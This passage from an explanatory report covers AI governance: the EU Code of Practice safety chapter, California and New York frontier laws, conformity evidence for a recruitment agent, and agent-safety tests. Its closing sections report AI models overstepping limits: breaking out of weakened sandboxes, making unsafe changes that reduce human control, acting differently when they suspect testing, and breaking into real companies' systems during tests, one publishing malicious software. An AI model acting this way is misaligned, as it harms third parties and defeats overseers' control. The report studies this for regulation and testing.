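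More than two dozen companies had signed the Code of Practice by December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had then signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had publicly refused to sign. Companies that refuse to sign must still meet the duties in the Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

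For many signatories, the safety chapter has no practical effect because their models are not advanced enough. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting said they assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

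### The safety chapter as a procedure

The developer first writes a framework describing how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework sets out measurable tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier requires. It also estimates when the developer's models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. The developer must give the framework final approval within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

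The developer then identifies the risks. It must always consider four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It must also look for others, such as risks to infrastructure, privacy or non-discrimination, and write scenarios showing how each risk might occur.

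The developer then needs criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable. For the four fixed risks, it must define tiers by what a model can do, including at least one tier that the current model has not reached. It must also add a safety margin for weaknesses in its tests and safeguards. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model enters the highest cyberattack tier if it can complete half of a set of simulated break-ins without human help. A new model completes 40%, but the developer's past tests have understated its models' abilities by up to 15 percentage points. The new model's true rate could therefore be as high as 55%, so the developer should treat it as having reached that tier and apply the corresponding safeguards.

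The evaluations must bring out the full range of the model's abilities. Testers must be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model, and they must guard against "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs badly in a test. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one that has already passed, or the developer has searched early and found nobody qualified. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

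The developer may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise, it must hold the model back, restrict access or withdraw it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Safeguards might include filtering the model's output, training it to refuse certain requests, or limiting access to vetted users. The developer must also protect the weights against theft by outsiders or its own staff, and against unauthorized copying by the model itself.

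The developer sends the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases the model. The report must justify the developer's decision that the risks are acceptable and describe the conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that the AI Office can judge the results itself. A developer acting in good faith may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version. The developer must generally send an update every six months for its most capable models.

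This gives the AI Office information much earlier than national authorities will get it about the recruitment agent. A signatory has to send its reasoning without being asked, whereas the recruitment company keeps its risk management file until somebody asks for it.

After release, the developer monitors the model and reports serious incidents. The reporting deadlines match those for high-risk systems, but the Code adds a 5-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

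### What the Code requires for agents

The European Commission's service desk points to several passages of the safety chapter that deal with autonomy and agents. They appear at different stages of the procedure:

- When identifying risks, the developer considers "capabilities to operate autonomously", long-term planning, and "capabilities to use tools", including control of a computer.
- It also considers the model's circumstances, such as "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" and "level of human oversight (e.g. degree of model autonomy)".
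- In its evaluations, it must "match the expected use context (e.g. equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access)". Scaffolding is the software that lets a model work through a task in steps.
- Its safeguards may include "techniques to enable safe ecosystems of AI agents", such as identifiers for models, special communication protocols and incident monitoring.

The rule on evaluations has the most practical effect. It means that a developer that expects customers to connect its model to email and calendars cannot test it only in a chat window. The passage on safe ecosystems is much weaker because it is one of eight example safeguards, and a signatory can choose others.

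The Code also requires a developer to reassess its model and update the Model Report if access to additional tools materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risk. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the full assessment before releasing the change. The Code's glossary treats versions with access to different tools as different versions of a model, so this rule is best read as covering a developer that gives its model control of a web browser, even without further training.

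### Who inside the company is responsible

Commitment 8 of the Code concerns who manages these risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment through its wording, context and purpose, and compares it with best practice in other safety-critical industries. The report concentrates on Measure 8.1, which it considers most in need of clarification. That measure requires the company to allocate four responsibilities, and the company must describe the allocation in its framework.

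The Code includes a model arrangement for larger companies:

| Responsibility | What it involves | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Supervising the whole risk process | A committee of the supervisory board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | Managing the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | Carrying out risk assessments and checking the process | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
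| Assurance | Telling the board whether the process is adequate | The head of internal audit or someone similar, with outside help as appropriate |

Under the Code, a signatory is presumed to have fulfilled Measure 8.1 if it adopts this arrangement and the arrangement suits the risks of its models. Signatories may choose a different arrangement. A company without an internal audit department is not automatically in breach, because the general text refers to internal and external assurance providers only "if available". But it loses the presumption and has to defend its own solution.

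The separation matters most just before a launch. If the head of product wants to release an agent but the risk officer's team has not finished testing its use of tools, the Code does not specify which of them decides. The Model Report must describe how the company decided to proceed, but the AI Office may not receive it until the day of release. A company that takes Commitment 8 seriously should therefore state in its framework whether the risk officer can stop a launch or only object to it.

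Measure 8.2 also requires that the responsible people have staff, money, information and computing power. Risk officers need the computing power because they have to run the model to assess it. Measure 8.3 requires a healthy risk culture, signs of which include staff feeling able to raise concerns and no retaliation against those who take them to the authorities.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades companies' frameworks on similar features, including an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and a board committee on risk. Several of its criteria concern whether the framework includes such a role, which is much easier to establish than whether the risk officer has ever delayed a release.

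### When one company makes both the model and the agent

Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, divides the value chain into model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers. A developer that sells an agent built on its own model is both a model provider and an integrator, and it has the duties of each. If it entered the recruitment market, they would be as follows:

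| | The model | The recruitment agent |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | Its capabilities | Its intended purpose |
| Main duties | Article 53, and Article 55 if it has systemic risk | Transparency now, Articles 8 to 17 from December 2027 |
| Harm to assess | Systemic risk, under Article 55 | Harm to the health, safety or rights of applicants and others |
| Who supervises the provider | AI Office | AI Office, with some exceptions |

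The developer cannot use one assessment in place of the other. Evidence that a model gives no useful help with a cyberattack does not show that the agent treats older applicants fairly, or vice versa. Some work can serve both, such as tests of how well the model resists hidden instructions in a document.

The Code's monitoring duty also expressly covers the model as part of the signatory's own AI systems, and a material change in how those systems use the model can be a reason to update the Model Report. Launching a new agent may therefore reopen the assessment of a model that has been on sale for months.

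Under recital 31 of the EU's amending regulation, the AI Office also supervises deployers of the agent that belong to the developer's corporate group. National authorities still supervise employers outside the group that use the agent, so a complaint about one rejected applicant could involve two authorities.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents increase the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers. Combining the first two roles removes one of these gaps, because a developer that builds its own agent can inspect the model's training and test results directly. The independent recruitment company depends on Article 53 and its contract for that information. The developer still knows little about what happens inside an employer's office.

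### Frameworks under California and New York law

Two American states also regulate developers of the most powerful models, and both require the largest developers to publish a safety framework. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. The amended law closely tracks California's, with a few important differences, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

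Both laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The framework duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

| | California | New York | EU safety chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, for signatories |
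| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public may get a summary |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes, by statute | Yes, by statute | Yes, as a commitment under a voluntary code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Set by the Act, not the Code |

New York requires large developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in the words of the law firm Davis Polk. California also requires them to comply with their published frameworks, and treats failure to do so as a violation in itself. In the EU, a signatory to the Code that departs from its framework must record the departure and the reasons in its next framework assessment, and plan remedies if it might happen again. But the Code is not a statute, so the Commission would have to show that the developer had breached Article 55.

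The state laws are therefore stricter about keeping to the framework, while the EU Code is much more detailed about what the framework must contain. New York may narrow this difference, because amendments to the RAISE Act gave its Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the same amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

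Federal opposition makes the future of both laws less certain. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned in January that the Department of Justice could challenge the RAISE Act. The order does not itself suspend any state law. Only a court ruling or an act of Congress could do that, so developers still have to prepare for New York's start date.

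### Should a company write its own limits?

One argument for letting developers set their own risk limits is that legislators don't know where to set them. There is no agreed figure, for example, for how capable of cyberattacks a model may be before its release becomes unacceptable, and the developer has the best access to the model. Fixed numbers also become outdated. The safety chapter's drafters expected the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations to stop singling out the most advanced models within a few years. In New York, Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". A company's own framework can be specific, and the company can revise it when better tests appear.

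A signatory sets its own limits, but it must cover the four fixed risks, define tiers that can be measured, and explain to the AI Office why its criteria make the risk acceptable. CSET called the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thought it might shape expectations worldwide.

The main argument against punishing developers only for departing from their own frameworks is that it rewards modest promises. Suppose two developers set limits on how often their safeguards may fail to stop a request for help with a cyberattack. One promises at most 1% and the other at most 10%, and later tests find failure rates of 3% and 8%. The first developer has broken its framework and the second has not, although the first developer's model is safer. A careful lawyer will therefore advise a company to promise 10%.

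Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that providers' broad discretion under the AI Act and industry's role in setting standards could weaken the Act's constraints on agents. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act makes systemic risk a flexible and uncertain legal category instead of resolving the uncertainty. If so, the AI Office will find it hard to prove that a limit of 10% is too high. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that researchers have proposed outside audits, verification and standards to make up for the weaknesses of voluntary self-governance.

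Article 55 of the EU AI Act guards against modest promises better than a duty to follow a framework does, because it applies whatever the framework contains. The AI Office can therefore object to the 10% limit itself, at least in principle. To do so, it needs experts who can judge such a figure, and the drafters urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. On balance, letting providers set their own limits is defensible while nobody knows the right level, provided that an authority can reject a lenient one.

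The Code offers less protection against a company relaxing a limit that its next model is about to exceed. The company must justify the new limit and record how and why it changed the framework, but it does not need the AI Office's approval. The Code would be stronger if it barred companies from applying a relaxed limit to any model they have already begun to evaluate.

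## What documents, certificates and disclosures can prove

From December 2027, the company that sells the recruitment agent must be able to show that the agent meets the high-risk requirements. The AI Act requires the company to produce several documents for this purpose. The company may also buy a management-system certificate or publish its test results, though the Act requires neither.

Some of this evidence shows that the company follows a procedure, such as testing each version for age bias. Other evidence shows how the agent behaves, such as how often it wrongly rejects applicants over 55. A company can follow its procedure and still sell a biased agent if the test is poor.

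### The evidence the Act creates

The technical documentation is the largest item. Article 11, as amended in the Official Journal of the European Union, requires the provider to prepare it so that it demonstrates compliance and lets authorities and notified bodies assess the system.

Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, including the intended purpose, the main design choices and the reasons for them, components from other companies, the data, the oversight measures, the risk management system and any planned changes. The provider must also describe how the system interacts with other software, and the recruitment company would naturally list its agent's tools and permissions there.

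Most of this describes design and procedure. The evidence of how the system behaves is in the test reports, which the people responsible must date and sign, and in the accuracy figures for the groups the provider intends the system to be used on. An authority can use these to learn how the agent scored the test applications, but the company chose those applications.

| Evidence | Who writes it | Who may see it | What it shows |
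|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Provider | Authorities on request, and any notified body involved | Mostly design and procedure; the test reports show behaviour before sale |
| Risk management file | Provider | Authorities on request | The provider's reasoning, and how its controls performed in tests |
| Logs | The system, automatically | The provider or deployer that controls them; authorities on request | Behaviour in real use, if the system records the right events |
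| Declaration of conformity | Provider | Authorities on request, and usually the public through the EU database | That the provider takes responsibility |
| EU database entry | Provider | The public, with exceptions | That the provider registered the system, and what it claims about it |

Only the logs record what the agent did to real applicants, and they are also the evidence most likely to disappear. A provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but it only has to keep the logs it controls for six months, unless other law requires longer. An applicant who discovers a pattern of discrimination a year after her rejection may find that the company has fully documented how the agent was meant to work but has no record of how it handled her CV. The company should keep the logs of rejections for longer, as far as data protection law allows.

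The declaration of conformity is a short signed form that identifies the system, states that it complies, and names the standards the provider used. By signing it, the provider assumes responsibility for compliance, which helps an authority identify whom to pursue. The declaration adds no evidence that the agent treats applicants fairly.

The 2026 amendments let small and medium-sized companies, and slightly larger ones, supply the Annex IV information on a simplified form that the Commission must create. The form may shorten the description, but the company must still meet the same requirements and will need the full test results if an authority doubts a figure.

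### What the public can look up

Before selling a system in most Annex III categories, the provider must register it in a public EU database. The entry gives the system's intended purpose, a basic description of its data and operating logic, the declaration of conformity and the instructions for use. The instructions are the most useful part because they include the level of accuracy the provider has tested. A rejected job applicant will be able to look up this figure, which the employer might never have shown her. The figure is still only the provider's claim, but researchers and competitors can test it because it is public.

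The public will see much less information about some state uses of AI. Under Article 49 of the EU AI Act, systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the EU database that only authorities can access. Providers of systems for critical infrastructure register them nationally.

The 2026 amendments did not change the registration entry for high-risk systems but shortened the one for systems exempt under Article 6(3). Recital 22 in the Official Journal of the European Union calls their registration "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but says the content should be simpler and more proportionate. The regulation therefore deleted two of the nine points on the form: a short summary of the provider's grounds for claiming the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available.

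The provider must still state which exemption it relies on. A reader of the database will therefore see that a company says its CV tool performs a narrow procedural task, but not why. Since the company must still document its full reasoning for the authorities, the deletion spares it from writing perhaps one paragraph. Applicants and journalists cannot demand that document, so they lose the only explanation they would have had.

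### Who checks the provider's work

The recruitment company will carry out its conformity assessment by "internal control". Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps: the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and then verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale are consistent with that documentation.

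None of these steps requires a new test of the agent. The guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* describes the assessment as a check on whether the provider has done the work. Under Annex VI, the provider must verify that its quality system and documentation comply, so if the file contains a test report, the provider must judge whether the results are good enough. The guide understates this task when it says the assessment verifies that a quality system and documentation exist.

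An outside assessment can produce evidence of a system's behaviour from somebody other than the seller. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation, and keeps the quality system under surveillance afterwards. It may demand more evidence or tests, and if the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. The certificate for an Annex III system lasts at most four years, and the notified body must reassess the system to extend it.

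According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, providers in every area of Annex III except biometrics must assess their own systems through internal control. Biometric providers may do the same if they have fully applied harmonised standards covering the requirements. Those standards do not exist yet, so biometric providers currently need outside assessment by a notified body, which will become optional once the standards appear.

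The 2026 amendments make the AI Office responsible for any outside assessment the Act requires for systems the Office supervises. The Commission must entrust the work to notified bodies, and the provider pays them.

According to a recital to the Act, self-assessment is suitable for "an initial phase" because certifiers have limited experience with AI and the risks are different in nature. The Commission can extend outside assessment to the other seven areas. Self-assessment is reasonable in a new field, because a certifier that has never measured bias in a ranking would add cost and little knowledge. But it means that an employer will buy the recruitment agent based on a CE marking that the seller awarded itself. The employer can at least tell whether a notified body took part, because the body's identification number would then follow the marking.

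### What the presumption of conformity covers

A harmonised standard gives providers a presumption of conformity only once its reference is published in the Official Journal. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission reviews the finished standard and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to publish the reference.

The presumption of conformity applies only to requirements that the standard covers. It also depends on actual conformity, so a provider that names a standard in its declaration but skipped half of the tests doesn't get the presumption. Even a provider that met the whole standard can lose it if an authority shows that the system fails the legal requirement. For example, if the recruitment agent rejects nurses because they trained abroad, following every clause of the standard doesn't make that lawful.

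EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, is the first standard written for the Act. Sources differ on its legal status mainly because they were published at different times. In the summer, CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reported that the standard had been approved in June and that the Official Journal was expected to cite it later in the year. The Journal has since done so, and Digital Policy Alert records that the standard became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the publication of Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

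Read strictly, Article 40(1) of the Act gives no presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system, even though the European Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal. Article 40(1) attaches the presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, and the Commission described the same scope in its request to the standards bodies. The 2026 amendments support the opposite reading, because they refer to a presumption of conformity with obligations in the section that contains Article 17. In practice, an authority will probably accept the standard as sufficient for Article 17, since the Commission requested and cited it to support the duty there.

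### What EN 18286 asks of a company

The final standard is on sale, but the contents and introduction of the enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), are free to read. The standards bodies revised the draft after a failed vote, so the final details may differ. The draft defines quality as compliance with all the Act's requirements for providers. Under the draft, a provider has to identify those requirements, write a strategy for meeting them, assign responsibilities, and ensure that its staff are competent.

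Other clauses cover design, verification and validation, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale, serious incidents and the correction of failures. An annex describes how to consult interested parties about fundamental rights. The recruitment company, for example, might ask a group representing older workers which errors matter most before it sets its limits. A company that already runs a quality system under another law, as makers of medical devices do, can add these elements to it instead of building a second one.

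The standard can require the recruitment company to plan its validation but, like the draft on risk management, it probably lets the company decide how many wrongful rejections are too many. Conformity with the standard is good evidence that the company has an orderly way of finding and correcting faults, but only indirect evidence that few faults remain. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says the standard "changes everything", which is too strong a description of what it does for a provider of agents.

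The standards that apply more directly to the product are unfinished. The risk management standard is still a draft, as are CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), on logging, and *prEN 18282* (2026), on cybersecurity, both of which appeared in Slovenian draft editions in July 2026. The standards on transparency, human oversight, accuracy and data are also still in development. The recruitment company therefore cannot yet obtain a presumption that its agent meets any of Articles 9 to 15.

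### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate adds

Many software companies advertise a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management-system standard. An outside auditor checks that the company has policies, assigns responsibility, assesses the effects of its AI systems and reviews its own performance. The company chooses which activities the certificate covers, and a certificate for its customer-support department is no evidence about its recruitment agent. An employer should therefore read the scope before relying on the certificate.

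Even a certificate with the right scope concerns the organisation. The auditor may confirm that the company has a procedure for finding age bias, and look at records of its use, without giving the agent two CVs that differ only in the applicant's age. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also gives no presumption of conformity with the Act. A certified company can still reuse its documents where ISO/IEC 42001 matches the draft of EN 18286, which has an annex showing the corresponding clauses.

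Evidence about the product, by contrast, might be a test report on one version of the agent, with a stated model, set of tools and permissions. For example, it might show that the agent scored 10,000 pairs of applications that differed only in the applicant's age, and that in 0.3% of the pairs (an invented figure) only one of the two applications passed the interview cut-off. If the company replaces the model the next day, that result no longer describes what it sells. The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid because it never depended on how that model ranked applicants.

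### What developers of agents publish

The best survey of what companies disclose about their agents is *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by researchers at Cambridge, MIT, Harvard and other institutions. They used AI research tools to find 95 candidates and kept 30 that met three sets of criteria on 31 December 2025:

- Agency: the agent works with little oversight, pursues complex goals, changes things outside itself and handles a range of tasks. It had to meet all of these.
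- Impact: the agent attracts at least 10,000 searches or 20,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, or its developer is worth at least $1 billion or belongs to certain industry groups or safety commitments. One of these was enough.
- Practicality: the agent is publicly available, works without software engineering, and serves general purposes. Again it had to meet all of them.

The last criterion excludes products built for a single field, so a dedicated recruitment agent would not qualify. The index is better evidence about general office agents, which an employer might also use to rank applicants.

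Seven of the researchers coded 30 agents on 45 points each, for a total of 1,350 entries. Each of the seven handled particular topics across all the agents, and a second person reviewed every entry. The researchers relied on public documents, websites and demonstrations, and did not test how the agents behave. The developers had four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded in any form, and they gave substantive comments on four of the agents.

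The researchers wrote "None" when they had confirmed that something was absent and "None found" when they could find no public information. They marked 227 of the 1,350 entries (17%) "None found". The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* gives an earlier count of 198. On the eight points about safety and evaluation, 135 of 240 entries (56%) lacked public information. The share was highest for agents sold to businesses (66%) and lowest for chat products (44%).

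| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A bug bounty or a channel for reporting vulnerabilities | 18 |
| A reference to an AI safety framework | 15 |
| No documentation of a safety framework | 10 |
| Results on tests of capability | 9 |
| A system card (a report on tests and risks) for the agent itself | 4 |
| Documented testing by a third party | 3 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
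| No internal safety results | 25 |

These figures count agents, and several companies have more than one. The AI Agent Index website lists 22 developers, and three of them, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, account for ten agents. If all ten are among the 15 agents with a safety framework, which seems likely, then at most eight of the 22 companies have one, well below the half that the paper reports. The three agents with documented outside testing come from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI.

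A framework or a model test may also cover only the language model and not the agent built on it. An agent's behaviour also depends on its planning, tools, memory and rules. Leon Staufer, the lead researcher, told the university that many developers "tick the AI safety box" by reporting on the language model while disclosing little about the agent. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page reports that 13 of the agents had frontier levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them.

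Business products more often come with certificates. The researchers found compliance standards for all but five agents, including ISO/IEC 42001 and several standards for information security. A buyer may still learn little from these. For example, companies use HubSpot's Breeze to build agents for their own workflows. HubSpot documents the product's compliance with security and privacy rules and names a firm that tried to break into it, but publishes neither the method nor the results of that test. A buyer can conclude that HubSpot takes data security seriously, but cannot tell how often an agent built with Breeze takes an action its user did not want.

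The index describes the end of 2025, and no 2026 edition appears to have been published by early December. Developers have released new versions since then, so the index's figures should not count against any particular product on sale today.

### Does silence mean that controls are missing?

A company may have good reasons to keep its test results private. Detailed results can help attackers, and a business customer may receive them under a confidentiality agreement. The index acknowledges that relying on public information may miss internal evaluations. The AI Act requires providers to write technical documentation for authorities but does not require them to publish it. A provider could therefore meet every requirement in Articles 9 to 15, publish only its database entry, and still receive "None found" for most of the index's safety points.

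A developer's silence about test results is still weak evidence that it hasn't properly tested its agents, since a company with good results has a commercial reason to publish them. The strength of that evidence depends on how often companies that test their agents publish the results. As an invented example, suppose half of all developers have properly tested their agents and 40% of those publish. Among 100 developers, 20 publish, 30 have tested but stay silent, and 50 have no tests to publish. A silent developer then has a 30 in 80 chance, or 37.5%, of having tested, compared with 50% for all developers. If 90% of those with tests published, the chance would fall to about 9%.

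Nobody knows what share of their safety tests developers publish. The developers of nine agents published capability results, often without matching safety results, which shows that they are willing to publish favourable numbers. They may also have run safety tests without publishing them, since customers choosing a product ask about capability first. The low response to the researchers' request for corrections is also ambiguous, because a busy company may ignore an academic survey whether or not it has unpublished safety results.

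The index is therefore strong evidence that outsiders cannot check most agents from public documents, but it doesn't reliably show how many agents lack controls. It concludes that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that structured requirements may be needed. Its figures support that conclusion even if every company that reports no tests has excellent private ones, because a buyer still cannot distinguish such a company from one that has none.

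An employer can get some of the missing evidence by asking, before it signs a contract, for the test reports and the version and settings they apply to. Job applicants don't have that bargaining power. From December 2027 the public database should give them the instructions and accuracy figures for newly marketed recruitment agents, but it will contain nothing about a general office agent whose provider has consistently excluded high-risk uses.

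## What tests and incidents show about agents staying within limits

From December 2027, the provider of a recruitment agent will have to test it before sale against thresholds the provider set in advance. The AI Agent Index found that few developers publish safety results for their agents. Most public evidence on whether agents keep to their limits therefore comes from academic benchmarks, a few developers' own tests, and a series of 2026 incidents in which AI models broke into real companies' systems.

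### An office benchmark with gradual requests

*Boiling the Frog*, a benchmark that Bisconti and colleagues published in May 2026, tests whether an office agent will make a dangerous change if a user works up to it slowly. The agent works on typical company files, such as procedures, access records, training logs and monitoring rules, and can only list, read and write them. A simulated employee starts with harmless edits and later asks for a change that creates a risk. The benchmark is meant to cover harms such as a weakened approval rule or a falsified training record. It has 157 conversations of up to 20 requests each. Some contain two risky requests, and others contain none and serve as controls.

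The test software records every file before and after each request. The agent fails only if it leaves a file in a state that the researchers had defined as unsafe. Its replies to the employee do not count, so it fails if it warns about the change and then makes it, but passes if it agrees and never saves the file. This is a sensible measure because an agent's doubts do not help an applicant if it then deletes the approval step.

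Across nine models, 44.4% of 1,403 judged outcomes were unsafe. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest unsafe rate, 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the highest, 92.9%. The worst category was loss of human control, where the average unsafe rate was 93.3% and every model's rate was at least 70%. Loss of human control is one of the four risks that signatories to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must always consider.

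An agent could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so the low rates need checking against the harmless controls. The agents refused in only 5 of 1,020 control cases. But when Bisconti and colleagues ran GPT-5.3 inside OpenAI's coding software Codex, unsafe outcomes fell to 3.8%, and the agent also did less of the harmless work. With Claude Haiku 4.5 inside Claude Code, the unsafe rate stayed close to the original, at 24.4%. A score therefore applies to a particular combination of model, software and environment. The recruitment company cannot copy its model's score into the technical file, so it has to run such a test on its own agent, with the tools and permissions that customers will get.

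In this benchmark, a person requested each harmful change, so the results are mainly evidence about foreseeable misuse and provide little evidence about agents that exceed their instructions unprompted. The overall rate also does not show how much the slow build-up matters, since an agent might have made the same change if the employee had asked for it at once. Several of the models are small, cheap versions that developers have since replaced or surpassed, although a company that processes 20,000 applications a year may well choose a cheap model.

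Syed and colleagues point out that the best-known agent benchmarks measure what agents can accomplish, which is a poor guide to whether they stay within limits. They also warn against comparing results across studies, because the tasks, assumed attackers and reporting differ. The 44.4% above is therefore not comparable with the much lower percentages below.

### Tests in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic has tested for a different failure, in which an agent reaches outside its sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer system that limits which files, credentials and networks the agent can use. The results for Claude Mythos 5.2 appeared with the model's release in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that when Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox, the model used credentials or files from outside it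 in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Claude Mythos 5.

The sandbox was deliberately weak, so these figures show how often a model crosses a boundary when it has the opportunity, not how often it would escape a sound sandbox, where the same attempts might all fail. The 3.1% rate applies to the test scenarios and not to everyday tasks, since most office work doesn't leave a password where the model could find it. The rate also counts reading a configuration file and using an administrator's credentials equally, though the second could do far more damage.

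The fall from 39% to about 3% is too large to be due to chance with any reasonable number of scenarios. The gap between 3.1% and 3.3% could easily be due to chance, since even with 1,000 scenarios per model it would be a difference of only two cases.

Better training is the obvious explanation for the fall, but newer models may instead be noticing that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as much less likely than its recent predecessors to act outside its boundaries. Anthropic had also widened its tests to include impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, though it acknowledged that the testing "still has limits". Pogorelec reports that Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that it was being tested than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

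A model can also stay within its sandbox and still do what a malicious user asks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in production, refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared. A provider that relies on low boundary-crossing rates therefore needs separate evidence on misuse.

Outside testers sometimes find problems that a developer's own tests miss. A partner testing Mythos 5.1 saw it exploit a vulnerability in a sandbox to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

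### When models entered real systems during tests

Anthropic regularly gives its models cybersecurity exercises in which they must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In 2026 it disclosed four incidents in which models doing these exercises broke into the systems of real organisations. The incidents involved seven test runs and four models: Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7, an early version of Opus 4.6, and a research model for internal use. All the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

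In the tests described in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompts told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had in fact left the machines connected. The stated limit only described the environment and did not tell a model what to do if it found a connection. The prompts also did not specify which systems the model could attack. Anthropic thinks its models would probably not have gone online at all if the prompts had made this clear.

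Network isolation should have enforced the limit. The wording of the prompt mattered so much because that isolation failed. Neither company had checked every path to the internet before the tests began, and nobody was watching the logs closely enough to see the problem as it happened.

Anthropic discovered the breaches only because another company had a similar accident. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began searching 141,006 old test runs, and it found three incidents the next day. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed nothing. The search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation organisation. It then scanned about 481 million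 transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no other case as serious.

The models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, because its name matched the fictional target's. The internal model stopped once it concluded its target was real, but this may have been luck, since it usually carried on when Anthropic reran it from points in the same transcript.

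Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, and it published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September, after learning more, it had concluded that the models had dismissed evidence in ways that let them continue, and had been reckless in pursuit of their task. It also regretted making strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. Both explanations can be true. The company still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, so a provider choosing controls can learn more from the open network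 than from the models' conduct. That conduct does show how little protection remained once the network control had failed.

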